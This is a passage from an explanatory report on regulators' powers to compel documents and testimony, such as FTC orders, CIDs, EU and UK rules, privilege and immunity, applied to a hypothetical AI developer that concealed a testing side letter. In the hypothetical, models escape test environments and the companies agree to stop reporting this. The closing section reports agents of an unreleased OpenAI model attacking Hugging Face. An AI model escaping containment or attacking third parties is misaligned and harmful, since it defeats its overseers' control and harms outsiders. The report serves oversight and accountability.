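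Leaving the word undefined can be just as bad. Under the 2024 order, a term that a company considered vague took the meaning the company most often gave it in ordinary business. FTC staff avoided most of this risk by naming side letters in the first request and by asking elsewhere about any "agreement or expectation" of exclusivity.

A better demand to Quillmere might read like this in outline:

1. Produce every agreement between Quillmere and the investor, or any company or fund that either of them controls or manages, that concerns the investment, the supply of compute, or the testing or release of any model. "Agreement" means any promise, waiver, understanding or expectation, written or spoken, binding or not, whatever its title and whoever signed it.
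2. Produce all drafts of those agreements and the messages that went with them.
3. Produce everything that the board and senior managers received about how long to test the model or when to release it.
4. List every payment between the two groups, with its date, amount and purpose, and the contract term that triggered it.
5. State in writing, under oath, whether anyone has told the investor that it may shorten, waive or influence safety testing. If so, give the names and dates, and what each person said.
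6. If Quillmere once had a document that these items cover and no longer has it, state who held it last and what happened to it.

The demand should cover the period from the first contact between the two companies, since they may have agreed the side letter before the main contract, until Quillmere finishes responding. The 2024 order covered records only up to its own date, so it would have missed a letter signed a week later. The named record-holders should include the finance chief, the general counsel, the head of safety testing and whoever negotiated the deal, along with their assistants, who often keep the calendars.

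The regulator should send the investor a matching demand on the same day. Each company would then have to answer without knowing what the other would produce, roughly as Bristol-Myers Squibb and Apotex did.

Quillmere could fairly object that the third item might cover thousands of emails about ordinary scheduling. The U.S. Code requires a CID to describe documents clearly enough for the recipient to identify them. The recipient usually has 20 days to ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand, but most disputes end in negotiation before then. Here the regulator could ask for the agreements and the sworn answer within two weeks and accept the emails later. The first and fifth items would probably reveal the letter, while the emails would mainly show who knew about it.

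### Chats, drafts and records that nobody made

The FTC defined "document" more fully in its next big set of AI orders. Its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), which it used to study AI companion chatbots, covers chats, text messages, every draft, and files that a message links to. It also covers personal phones and laptops that employees use for company work. The period it covers runs until the company has fully complied.

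Regulators had good reason to name chats. Many of Google's internal chats were deleted after 24 hours unless employees chose to keep them, and Google left that choice to employees even after it had a legal duty to preserve evidence. A federal judge ruled in 2023 that Google had failed in that duty. Regulators should send the preservation letter before the demand, because a demand cannot recover deleted messages.

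Drafts can reveal more than final contracts. An early version of Quillmere's main contract might contain the three-week clause, crossed out, with the margin comment "move to separate letter". Board papers might explain why the investor accepted twelve weeks. Payment records are harder to dispute, because the bank and the other party have copies. If, four weeks after testing began, the investor made a payment that was due on release, the regulator would know that the twelve-week promise had somehow been broken, even without the letter.

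The dinner between the two chief executives left almost no documents for a regulator to demand. But civil investigative demands (CIDs) and Section 6(b) orders can also require written answers. The regulator could ask each company to list every discussion with a competitor about incident reporting, including discussions that nobody wrote down.

Lawyers usually write the answers to these demands, and they can report only what the executives tell them. If both executives deny the understanding, the regulator has two sworn denials that agree with each other. Missing minutes prove little on their own, since many innocent conversations aren't minuted either. The written answer is mostly useful later, if an insider or a stray message shows that it was false.

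### Four kinds of written demand

Authorities differ in how much they must suspect before they can send such a demand, and in what they may do with the response.

| Demand | Suspicion needed | Who approves it | Use of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 6(b) order | None | The FTC's commissioners, by vote | Studies and public reports without company secrets; the findings can inform later cases |
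| US CID (FTC) | Reason to believe that the recipient may have material relevant to a possible violation | One commissioner signs, under a resolution that the commissioners have passed | Civil cases, and sharing with other enforcers that promise confidentiality |
| UK information notice | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach in a competition case; none in a market study | Officials of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | The CMA's own legal functions, and some sharing with other authorities |
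| EU request under Regulation 1/2003 | A suspected infringement, or signs of restricted competition for an inquiry into a whole sector | Officials for a simple request; the European Commission for a binding decision | The purpose stated in the request, with exceptions for sharing among competition authorities |

In November 2023, FTC commissioners voted 3–0 for a resolution that authorises civil investigative demands (CIDs) in investigations of products that use AI or are claimed to use it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC authorizes use of compulsory process in artificial intelligence investigations* (2023). The resolution lasts ten years, during which staff do not need a new one for each AI case.

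The FTC cannot use Section 6(b) in place of a CID to investigate deception, though it looks like the most convenient of these powers. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency also generally needs White House clearance before it asks ten or more companies the same questions, unless it is investigating particular companies. FTC studies therefore often cover nine or fewer. This limit is less of a problem for studying advanced AI, which has few large developers, than it would be for studying every chip reseller.

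The European Commission can request information in two ways. A company may decline to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. A company must reply to a request made by decision. EU law restricts how the Commission can use the response more than US law restricts its regulators. If the Commission finds evidence of something unrelated, it cannot simply use that evidence in another case, but it can open a new investigation and request it again.

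None of these competition powers lets a regulator ask about safety in general. A secret right to shorten testing may not restrict competition, and if it doesn't, the CMA and the Commission would find it hard to justify demanding Quillmere's side letter under competition law. They would have a better case for asking about the dinner, because it involved two rivals. The EU's AI Act has a separate power to request information about AI models. In the United States, the FTC could use a CID if it had reason to think that Quillmere had misled customers about its testing.

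### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

The FTC's most detailed look at AI deals began in January 2024, when its commissioners voted 3–0 to send Section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The orders covered the three largest partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. According to public reports the FTC cites, by the end of the study Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

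The orders contained five requests:

- The first covered all agreements and related documents, including side letters, and the reasons for each deal.
- The second covered each company's influence over its partner, including board seats, regular meetings, and decisions about hiring, prices and product launches.
- The third covered studies for senior managers of how the deal might affect competition.
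- The fourth covered exclusivity, privileged access, restrictions on the partner's decisions, and market conditions for chips, cloud services and AI models.
- The fifth covered everything the company had given to other governments on these subjects, which would let FTC staff check whether it had told everyone the same story.

The companies provided information until September 2024, and the FTC published its staff report on January 17, 2025.

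Control rights varied from deal to deal. At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, and at least one let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer. Microsoft held an observer seat on OpenAI's board until giving it up in 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards. FTC staff noted that the cloud companies had used their rights to different degrees. The report shows that investors could influence developers, but not how often they changed a decision.

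Some exclusivity terms were public, such as Microsoft's position at the time as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but others were not. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the investor's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its own customers. FTC staff discussed this as a competition issue, but it also bears on safety because the release date depends partly on when another company is ready.

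According to public reports, Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, both of which had invested in it. At least one cloud company had said publicly that such commitments were separate from its investments, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed the developer's spending first among its reasons for the partnership. FTC staff could not have learned this from the contracts or public statements.

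Information also passed between the partners. At least one cloud company could see the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Some companies placed engineers inside their partner's teams, and at least one cloud company saw its partner's confidential revenue figures.

None of the five requests mentioned safety. The second, which asked about influence over product launches, probably covered an investor's right to hurry a release. But the FTC did not ask how long the developers tested their models, what the tests found, whether commercial deadlines had shortened the testing, or who could stop a release. It also did not ask about safety incidents or the terms for outside evaluators.

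Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the FTC to ask companies about safety, though what it asks depends on the subject of the study. In its 2025 orders on companion chatbots, the FTC asked how companies tested their products before release, which safeguards they considered and rejected, and the job title of whoever approved each version. It also demanded documents about concerns that employees had raised. With small changes, those questions would suit a study of advanced AI models. The FTC's 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has since covered safety incidents, but it used civil investigative demands (CIDs) rather than Section 6(b) orders.

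Commissioner Ferguson voted to publish the partnership report but objected to its chapter on possible effects because, in his view, a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). He seems right about market effects, which FTC staff said they had not analysed. His objection does not weaken the report's description of the contracts, which is the part most relevant to safety.

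The study took a year, and the deals kept changing during that time. Amazon, for example, invested another $4 billion in Anthropic two months after the companies stopped providing information. A regulator that wants to know the current terms of a deal would have to repeat the study or require companies to report amendments.

### The Microsoft cloud inquiry

The FTC has used CIDs for a narrower purpose in its investigation of Microsoft, which began in the last months of the Biden administration. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) describes the demand the agency sent Microsoft in late 2024 for information going back as far as 2016, including information on the cost of training AI models, its data centres, and its difficulty in finding enough computing power for customers. About a third of the questions concerned AI, and these reflected a worry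 that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI.

In early 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. It asked them whether Microsoft's licences make it harder to run Windows and Office on rival clouds, and how Microsoft bundles AI and security software with other products. The recipients were not suspects, but their contracts and records of lost sales can help the FTC check Microsoft's account. Rivals have their own reasons to make Microsoft look bad, so their documents probably deserve more weight than their opinions. One of Bloomberg's sources said many of the questions seemed to echo earlier work by UK regulators. As of February 2026, the FTC had not decided whether to bring a case.

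The same approach would help with Quillmere. An investor that lost the deal may have a draft in which Quillmere offered it control over testing, and a rejected compute provider may know how much capacity Quillmere tried to rent. Neither owes Quillmere any loyalty or has much reason to lie.

### How Enron's internal records explained its trades

Between December 1999 and December 2000, wholesale electricity prices in California rose more than tenfold, and blackouts followed. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, had plenty of data on prices and trades. In November 2000 it blamed tight supply and badly designed market rules, and said it did not have enough evidence to conclude that particular sellers had abused their position.

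Much of the missing evidence was in memos that Enron's lawyers had written in December 2000. FERC received them in May 2002, after Enron had gone bankrupt. The memos described trading schemes by the traders' nicknames, including one called "Death Star". The operator of California's grid paid companies to schedule power against the main flow on a crowded line, since this relieves congestion. In Death Star, Enron scheduled power in that direction while scheduling the same amount back to its starting point over lines outside the operator's control. Enron collected the payment without delivering any power or relieving the congestion.

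The grid operator could see only the half of the loop that crossed its own lines, so each trade looked helpful. Investigators learned from the memos what to look for. Within days, FERC wrote to more than 100 other electricity sellers, describing the schemes and requiring each to admit or deny under oath that it had used them.

Recordings added evidence of intent. Enron routinely taped its traders' phone calls, and federal investigators obtained many of the tapes. A public utility in Washington state, which was in a contract dispute with Enron, had recordings transcribed and released them in 2004 and 2005. In one call from January 2001, a trader asked staff at a Las Vegas power plant to find a reason to shut it down, whereas market data would have shown only that the plant had gone offline.

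The memos explained only part of the crisis. FERC staff concluded in 2003 that traders had manipulated the market, and that a real shortage and poor market rules had made the manipulation possible. For AI, the case suggests that usage logs and internal messages are most useful together. Logs might show that Quillmere stopped testing after three weeks, but only a message or memo would show whether it had finished early or the investor had told it to stop.

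### Legal privilege

FERC was lucky to get the Enron memos. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, which typically includes memos from outside lawyers about the legality of trading schemes. Enron's new management waived the privilege, but a company that still hoped to save its business might well have refused.

Privilege protects a lawyer's advice, but not the underlying facts or the contract. Quillmere could withhold a lawyer's memo on whether it must disclose the side letter, but emailing the letter to a lawyer would not make the letter privileged. In the United States, privilege also does not cover advice a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud. This exception could apply if Quillmere asked its lawyers to help it mislead the regulator.

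Companies sometimes claim legal privilege over too much, for example by copying a lawyer into ordinary business emails. The FTC's 2024 order therefore required a detailed log of withheld documents and made the lawyer in charge of the review attest to it in writing. The regulator can also use the log to find leads. If the log listed a memo titled "Investor letter: testing period", dated a week before Quillmere signed the main contract, the regulator would know what to ask about next.

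In EU competition investigations, legal privilege does not cover advice from a company's in-house lawyers, while in the US and the UK it generally does. Quillmere might therefore have to give the European Commission an in-house lawyer's memo that it could lawfully withhold from the FTC.

### Confidentiality clauses and trade secrets

Quillmere's side letter almost certainly forbids both parties to disclose it. This would not normally justify refusing a demand, because companies cannot use a contract to release themselves from a legal duty to the state. Most confidentiality clauses already allow disclosure when the law requires it. Foreign secrecy laws are a more serious obstacle, because obeying a demand in one country may break the law in another.

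However, the clause often requires a company to warn the other party before it discloses anything. If the regulator sends a demand only to Quillmere, the investor may hear about it the same afternoon, which is another reason to serve both at once.

Companies have a stronger claim to protection after they hand documents over. A compute contract can reveal prices, chip designs and data centre locations, which would be valuable to competitors. US law requires each CID to name a custodian, who takes charge of the material. It also exempts material from public-records requests if a company was compelled to supply it in an investigation of possible violations. A market study is not that kind of investigation, so companies rely more on a separate rule that bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In its 2024 order, the FTC also promised, with some exceptions,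 to give companies ten days' notice before disclosing anything they had marked confidential.

The FTC can share material with other enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential. Confidentiality protections are weaker for material that goes to Congress. The U.S. Code provision that limits access to material from the Justice Department's antitrust civil investigative demands expressly does not prevent disclosure to Congress or its committees, and the FTC cannot refuse Congress on confidentiality grounds either. A committee can then publish what it receives. Officials in the UK and the EU also have a legal duty of secrecy, and unlawful disclosure can be a crime in the UK.

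These protections make public reports less useful. FTC staff blacked out many passages in the partnership report and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a certain term. Readers cannot tell which developers had to launch their models on the investor's cloud at the same time as elsewhere, which customers and safety researchers might want to know. The FTC could see the names, so leaving them out of the report does not hinder enforcement, but it does limit public debate.

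### The risk of theft

AI developers may object that a regulator with a large store of their contracts and compute records would attract spies and criminals. Breaches at other regulators support this objection. In 2016 hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and took companies' unpublished earnings, which traders used to make about $4 million, according to the agency's later lawsuit. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, disclosed that attackers had been reading its staff's emails, some of which contained sensitive details about banks' finances. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then reduced the information they sent the agency electronically.

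An agency can also harm people by publishing the records it collects. In 2003 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) published more than a million Enron emails from its investigation. They included Social Security numbers and private messages from employees who had done nothing wrong, and FERC later had to remove many of the emails.

A regulator that gathers every large developer's records would know where the industry's data centres are, how much capacity they have and where they are vulnerable, which is more than any single law firm or lender knows. This weakens the usual reply to concerns about theft, which is that developers already share these contracts with investors, lenders, suppliers and law firms, any of which a hacker could attack, so a regulator's copy adds just one more place to steal from. That reply is reasonable for a single contract.

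The objection is a good argument for collecting fewer records and storing them more securely, but not for giving up written demands. To investigate the side letter, a regulator needs contracts, messages and payment dates. It does not need model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and probably the most valuable thing a thief could take. If it needs detailed chip logs, its staff could read them on a secured computer at the developer's office and take away only their notes. That would make it harder to compare several companies' records, and the developer could watch what the staff look up.

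The FTC could better protect the documents it demands. Its 2024 order strongly encouraged companies to encrypt their submissions but did not require it, and the agency accepted smaller submissions on CDs, DVDs and USB sticks. Those submissions could include the confidential terms of the world's three largest AI partnerships. A regulator could reasonably require encryption, keep the most sensitive files off any network, and delete its copies once a case and any appeals are over.

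## Compelled oral testimony

Compelled oral testimony consists of answers that a person is legally required to give to investigators, usually on the record and often under oath. It is a better way than a written demand to find out what Quillmere's chief executive and the rival's chief executive agreed over dinner, because investigators can ask follow-up questions and lawyers do not draft the answers.

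### What questioning can reveal

Besides uncovering unwritten promises, testimony helps investigators interpret documents they already have. Suppose Quillmere's side letter lets the investor cut testing to three weeks only when a release is "commercially urgent", but doesn't define the phrase. An investigator can ask each negotiator what the phrase meant to them, whether they discussed an example, and whether the investor has ever relied on it.

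Testimony can also show who knew what. An email log may prove that the head of safety testing received the side letter, but not that they opened it or understood that it overrode the main contract. This matters because an officer who certified a false answer in good faith has usually not committed a crime, while one who had read the letter may have.

Junior staff are often the best people to ask about further records. A finance assistant might mention that a document is nicknamed "the Larch note" and that its drafts are on a former colleague's laptop. The regulator could then write a more specific demand for documents.

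A witness can also claim to remember nothing. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) questioned Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, in 2017, she answered "I don't know" more than 600 times. The SEC still sued her for fraud the next year. An investigator who has documents can at least test whether such answers are believable.

### An FTC hearing from notice to transcript

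The FTC calls its private interviews under oath "investigational hearings". In a consumer protection case, it summons the witness with a civil investigative demand (CID). The U.S. Code requires the demand to give a date, time and place and to identify the investigator in charge. The law sets no minimum notice period.

The witness may learn little in advance about the subject of the investigation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2023) allows the FTC to explain an investigation's purpose by enclosing the commissioners' resolution, which can be as broad as the 2023 resolution on products that use AI. The agency publishes petitions to narrow or cancel a demand, except for confidential details, so an executive who wants to keep the investigation quiet may prefer to testify rather than file one.

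The hearing takes place in the federal court district where the witness lives, is found or does business, unless both sides agree on another place. The witness receives the federal court witness fee of $40 a day plus mileage. Only the witness, the witness's lawyer, FTC staff and whoever records the testimony may be in the room, unless the witness and the FTC official in charge agree to admit someone else. The official puts the witness under oath, and a stenographer records the testimony word for word.

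Companies often pay for their employees' lawyers, and sometimes the same lawyer represents both the company and the employee. This can discourage a Quillmere engineer from saying anything that would hurt the chief executive. Investigators can't choose the witness's lawyer, but they can ask at the start who is paying and whom else the lawyer represents.

When a witness testifies under an FTC civil investigative demand (CID), their lawyer may advise them privately about any question. When the FTC uses its separate subpoena power in competition cases, the lawyer may not consult the witness while a question is pending, except about privilege and similar protections. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has a similar restriction in its regulations. Since the FTC can use only CIDs in consumer protection cases, an AI executive in its current investigation could consult a lawyer privately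 before answering a difficult question.

The witness may refuse to answer only on the basis of a legal right or privilege, not because a question is embarrassing or the answer is a trade secret. The lawyer must state any objection briefly and without hinting at an answer, and the questioning then continues. If the witness still refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order an answer. The official can also adjourn the hearing after an objection and recall the witness later, by which time the FTC may have more documents.

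At the end of the testimony, the witness's lawyer can ask the official to let the witness clarify earlier answers, and the official would ordinarily agree. The witness can later read the transcript and change it, even in substance, but must give reasons. The investigator marks each change, so the FTC will see if the witness changed "I never discussed testing with the investor" to "I may have discussed testing with the investor". If the witness does not sign the transcript within 30 days, the investigator can sign it instead.

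The FTC gives a copy of the transcript only to the witness, and for good cause it can limit the witness to reading the transcript without keeping a copy. It should probably do this with Quillmere's chief executive, so that the rival's chief executive cannot study the answers before testifying. But it cannot stop the first witness's lawyer from describing the hearing to the second witness's lawyer.

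FTC staff can use the testimony to plan further demands, support a complaint or challenge a witness whose story changes at trial. They can also share it with other enforcement agencies, subject to the confidentiality rules that cover documents. Nobody at the hearing cross-examines the witness on behalf of the people the witness accuses, so a judge may give the testimony less weight than testimony that the other side has had a chance to challenge.

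### Individuals and company representatives

An individual testifies about what they personally know. The FTC can instead summon the company, which must choose one or more people to speak for it. The demand must describe the topics in reasonable detail. The representatives must testify about everything the company knows or can reasonably find out on those topics, and their answers bind the company under the Code of Federal Regulations.

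This makes it much harder for a company to avoid a question by saying "I don't know". If one topic is "all computing capacity used by Quillmere or its affiliates since January", the representative has to ask the finance team, the affiliates and the engineers before the hearing. If the representative then leaves out the 24,000 chips the affiliates bought, Quillmere has given a false answer under oath and can't blame a single employee for forgetting.

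However, the company chooses its representative and will usually pick someone calm and well rehearsed. That person may know nothing about the dinner except what the chief executive told them. The regulator should therefore question a representative about the compute and the contract, and the chief executive personally about the dinner. It may also want to question the employees who did the work, in case their memories differ from the company's prepared account.

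### Questions about the dinner

Suppose the investigator has a calendar entry for the dinner and a list of the incidents that each company reported. Quillmere's chief executive might face these questions:

1. When did you meet or speak to the rival's chief executive this year, and where?
2. What did you talk about at each meeting?
3. Did either of you mention models that had escaped a test environment? What did each of you say?
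4. How did Quillmere decide whether to report such incidents in the month before the dinner? How did it decide in the month after?
5. Who told the safety team about the change, and what reason did that person give?
6. Would it have surprised you if the rival had reported one of these incidents a month later? Why?
7. Whom have you told about the conversation, and how?

None of these questions contains the word "agreement", because the chief executive could take it to mean a signed contract and sincerely deny that one existed. The sixth question asks what the chief executive expected the rival to do, and an answer such as "yes, because we'd settled that" would be close to an admission. US courts can also infer an agreement from how companies behave, so an expectation that each would stay silent is useful evidence even if nobody made an explicit promise.

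The investigator should hold back the calendar entry until the witness has answered the first question. A witness could understandably forget one dinner among many, but leaving out the only private meeting of the year would be more suspicious. The fourth and fifth questions are harder to evade because other people know the answers. If Quillmere reported four minor escapes before the dinner and none of the next five, somebody must have changed the policy.

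The regulator should ask the rival's chief executive the same questions on the same morning in another room. The US Justice Department's antitrust lawyers could do this too, since the U.S. Code lets them demand oral testimony before filing a case. If both chief executives deny everything, the regulator can question the two heads of safety testing. It may still fail to prove what happened at the dinner, but it will have sworn explanations of why both companies stopped reporting at the same time, which it can check against the companies' records.

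### Interview powers compared

Other agencies' powers are designed differently. The table includes three UK bodies: the CMA, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which inspects workplaces, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees financial firms.

| Power | Who must answer | Notice | Use of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, by CID | Anyone who may have relevant information | Written demand with a date | Civil cases; also criminal cases, unless the witness claimed the right against self-incrimination |
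| SEC, by subpoena | Anyone in the United States with relevant information, once the SEC has ordered a formal investigation | Written subpoena with a date | As for the FTC |
| CMA, section 26A of the Competition Act 1998 | Any individual with relevant information | Written notice, which can require answers immediately | Competition cases against companies; barred from most prosecutions of the witness |
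| HSE, section 20 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | Anyone an inspector reasonably believes can give relevant information | None needed | Cases against the employer or others, but not against the witness |
| FCA, Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | The person under investigation and people connected with them; in some cases, anyone with relevant information | Written requirement with a date | Disciplinary cases, even against the witness; barred from most prosecutions of the witness |
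| European Commission, Regulation 1/2003 | Nobody, outside an inspection | By arrangement | Competition cases against companies |

Until January 2025, the CMA could compel answers only from people who had a past or present connection with a company under investigation, such as its managers and employees. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 removed that condition. If the CMA investigated Quillmere and its rival, it could now also question a banker who had heard about the dinner or an employee of a company that sold Quillmere chips. The wider power is especially useful for AI deals because many of the people who know the terms work for lenders, suppliers and advisers.

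An HSE inspector can question people on the spot. The witness may have one person of their choice present, often a lawyer or union representative, and must sign a declaration that the answers are true. Prompt questioning suits accidents, because witnesses forget quickly and colleagues soon start comparing accounts. An AI inspector with the same power could question engineers on the day a model escaped its test environment, before the company settled on an explanation.

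The HSE can compel people to answer questions, but nobody can use the answers against the person who gave them or that person's spouse or civil partner. Inspectors who suspect an individual of a crime therefore usually interview that person under caution, with a right to stay silent. They can still use an engineer's compelled answers against the employer, which would usually be the more important target for an AI regulator.

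The FCA puts more pressure on senior people because it can use a manager's compelled answers in a disciplinary case against that manager, and can fine managers or ban them from senior jobs in finance. AI executives hold no comparable licence. An AI regulator could compel them to answer in the same way, but it would have no disciplinary case in which to use the answers unless a law made executives personally responsible for safety.

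The SEC can compel testimony much as the FTC can. Before testimony, SEC staff give each witness a form warning that the agency may pass the answers to prosecutors. The SEC matters more now that AI developers are selling shares to the public. If Quillmere's share prospectus described twelve weeks of testing but omitted the investor's right to shorten it, the SEC could question executives about whether they had misled investors, even if no AI safety law covered the side letter.

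### Voluntary interviews in the EU

Under Regulation 1/2003, the main EU law on competition investigations, the European Commission can interview anyone who consents, so Quillmere's chief executive could decline. Someone who agrees faces no fine under the regulation for giving a misleading answer. During an inspection, officials can require staff to explain facts and documents connected with the inspection, but this power does not extend to a full interview with anyone they choose. In 2017, in a case brought by the chipmaker Intel, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission must record every interview it holds to collect information for an investigation.

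In its September 2024 evaluation of the regulation, the Commission identified the need for consent and the lack of penalties as limits on this power. The case for compulsion is fairly strong. People who want to help, such as complainants and companies seeking lower fines, already talk to the Commission, but people hiding their part in a secret agreement can refuse to be interviewed. A 2019 directive also requires every EU member state to let its national competition authority summon people to interviews. A national authority could therefore summon Quillmere's chief executive over an agreement, while the Commission, investigating the same agreement, would need the executive's consent.

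The main argument against compelling testimony is that it could expose individuals to national penalties that the Commission does not control. The Commission fines companies, but some member states can punish individuals for the same conduct, and a few can imprison them. A new power to compel testimony would need limits on how national authorities use the answers.

Between July and October 2025, the Commission consulted on revising the regulation, and it planned to propose new rules in 2026. Under the treaty article behind the current regulation, the member states' governments decide on such proposals after consulting the European Parliament, which can take more than a year. Until they adopt new rules, the Commission's interviews stay voluntary.

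### The right against self-incrimination

The right against self-incrimination protects people from having to help convict themselves of a crime. Courts in Europe and the United States accept this right but apply it at different points. They also treat people and companies differently.

The leading European case concerned Ernest Saunders, chief executive of the drinks company Guinness during a takeover battle in 1986. Guinness had secretly helped to keep its share price high. Government inspectors questioned Saunders nine times in 1987, and he risked prison if he refused to answer. Prosecutors later read long passages from the interviews to the jury that convicted him. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this use of the transcripts had made the trial unfair.

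In Saunders, the court objected to how prosecutors used compelled answers, but regulators could still compel them. The UK then restricted the use of compelled answers in criminal trials under many of its laws, so the CMA and the FCA can require answers that prosecutors mostly cannot use. The court also said the right against self-incrimination does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant. Quillmere's chief executive therefore could not use the ruling to keep the side letter out of a trial.

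Companies have much weaker protection. *Orkem v Commission* (1989) concerned written questions that the Commission had sent to a French chemicals company during a cartel investigation. The Court of Justice held that a company must answer factual questions and hand over documents, even if the answers or documents help to prove a violation, but that the Commission may not force the company to admit the violation. Under that rule, the Commission could ask Quillmere when the dinner took place and who attended, but could not demand that Quillmere explain how it had agreed with its rival to hide incidents.

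The Court of Justice gave individuals more protection in *DB v Consob* (2021). Consob, Italy's securities regulator, had fined a man €50,000 for repeatedly postponing a hearing in an insider-dealing investigation and then refusing to answer questions. The court ruled that individuals may stay silent if their answers could expose them to criminal penalties, or to administrative penalties that are criminal in nature. But this right does not entitle them to skip the hearing or delay it without good reason. If the EU introduces compulsory interviews, a Quillmere executive might have to attend but be allowed to refuse some questions.

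In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets individuals refuse to give answers that could incriminate them, even in a civil investigation. Some agencies specify how to claim this right. In product-safety hearings, for example, witnesses must do so themselves rather than through their lawyers, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). In a civil case, however, a judge or jury may conclude from a refusal that the answer would have been damaging.

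US companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, and their managers cannot use their own privilege to withhold company records. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), prosecutors demanded records from two companies that Randy Braswell owned and ran. Braswell argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that someone who holds records for a company must produce them anyway, but that prosecutors may not tell a jury that this particular person handed them over. Quillmere's chief executive could therefore refuse to talk about the side letter, but would still have to produce Quillmere's copy.

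### What use immunity gains and costs

US authorities can overcome a Fifth Amendment refusal by giving the witness use immunity, a guarantee that prosecutors will not use the compelled answers, or any evidence derived from them, against that witness. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that this guarantee is enough protection to let the government compel testimony. The government may still prosecute the witness, but it must prove that all its evidence came from sources wholly independent of the testimony.

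The FTC cannot grant immunity on its own. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, its staff must ask the Attorney General to approve an order, which gives the Justice Department a chance to object if it is planning its own case. Immunity does not protect a witness who lies or prevent the FTC from using the answers in a civil case.

Immunity would clearly be useful in the Quillmere case because only two people heard the conversation. If the rival's chief executive refuses to speak, an immunity order could compel testimony against both companies and Quillmere's chief executive. The government would probably have to give up prosecuting the rival's chief executive for the understanding, since it would struggle to show that any later evidence was independent of that testimony. It should therefore offer immunity to whichever chief executive seems less responsible, and only after looking for other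 evidence.

Compelling testimony under immunity can defeat a later prosecution, as it did in the case of Oliver North, a White House aide who had helped run secret arms sales to Iran. In 1987 Congress gave North immunity and compelled him to testify, and millions of people watched on television. The prosecutors had sealed the evidence they already held and avoided the coverage themselves. A jury convicted North on three counts in 1989, but an appeals court set the convictions aside a year later because what he told Congress might have influenced the trial witnesses. The prosecutors dropped the case in 1991, after a key witness said that North's testimony had affected his own.

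A foreign regulator can cause the same problem. In 2013 the FCA compelled two former Rabobank traders, Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, to answer questions about rigging Libor, a benchmark interest rate. It later gave their testimony to Paul Robson, a former colleague it was also investigating. Robson studied the transcripts, pleaded guilty in the United States and became an important prosecution witness. A New York jury convicted Allen and Conti in 2015. Two years later an appeals court threw out the case because the Fifth Amendment also applies to testimony compelled by a foreign government, and the prosecutors could not show that Robson's evidence was independent of the transcripts.

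This risk is serious because several countries may well investigate the same AI incident. A British inspector who compelled Quillmere's chief executive to explain the incident on the first day could unintentionally help the executive escape US prosecution. Regulators can reduce the risk by agreeing in advance who will question whom, and by keeping compelled transcripts away from other witnesses and from prosecutors. These steps slow cooperation, and in an emergency a regulator might reasonably decide that a quick answer matters more than a conviction.

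### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC is now using these powers on AI developers. Its investigation began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Capelouto and Gold reported that it began before an unreleased OpenAI model went out of control. In that incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. An FTC official said that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was already concerned about the companies but that the attack made the matter more urgent, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

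An official confirmed the investigation on September 30. The FTC planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives at leading AI developers and at the evaluator METR. About a week earlier, Ferguson had suggested that developers should be liable if they tell agents to carry out cybersecurity tests and the agents end up hacking someone.

On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators can use the marketing materials to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew.

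The demands for testimony followed on October 26. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that an FTC spokesperson confirmed sending them to Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had also received them. The spokesperson did not name the other recipients or their companies, so it was unclear whether they included OpenAI's executives or METR's staff. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that same day, has told them that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, and that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny.

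The FTC demanded testimony only twelve days after its 50-page demand for documents. It may have scheduled the hearings for much later, when it will have read the documents. Otherwise, it will have to question executives with little evidence to test their answers against, and may need to recall them.

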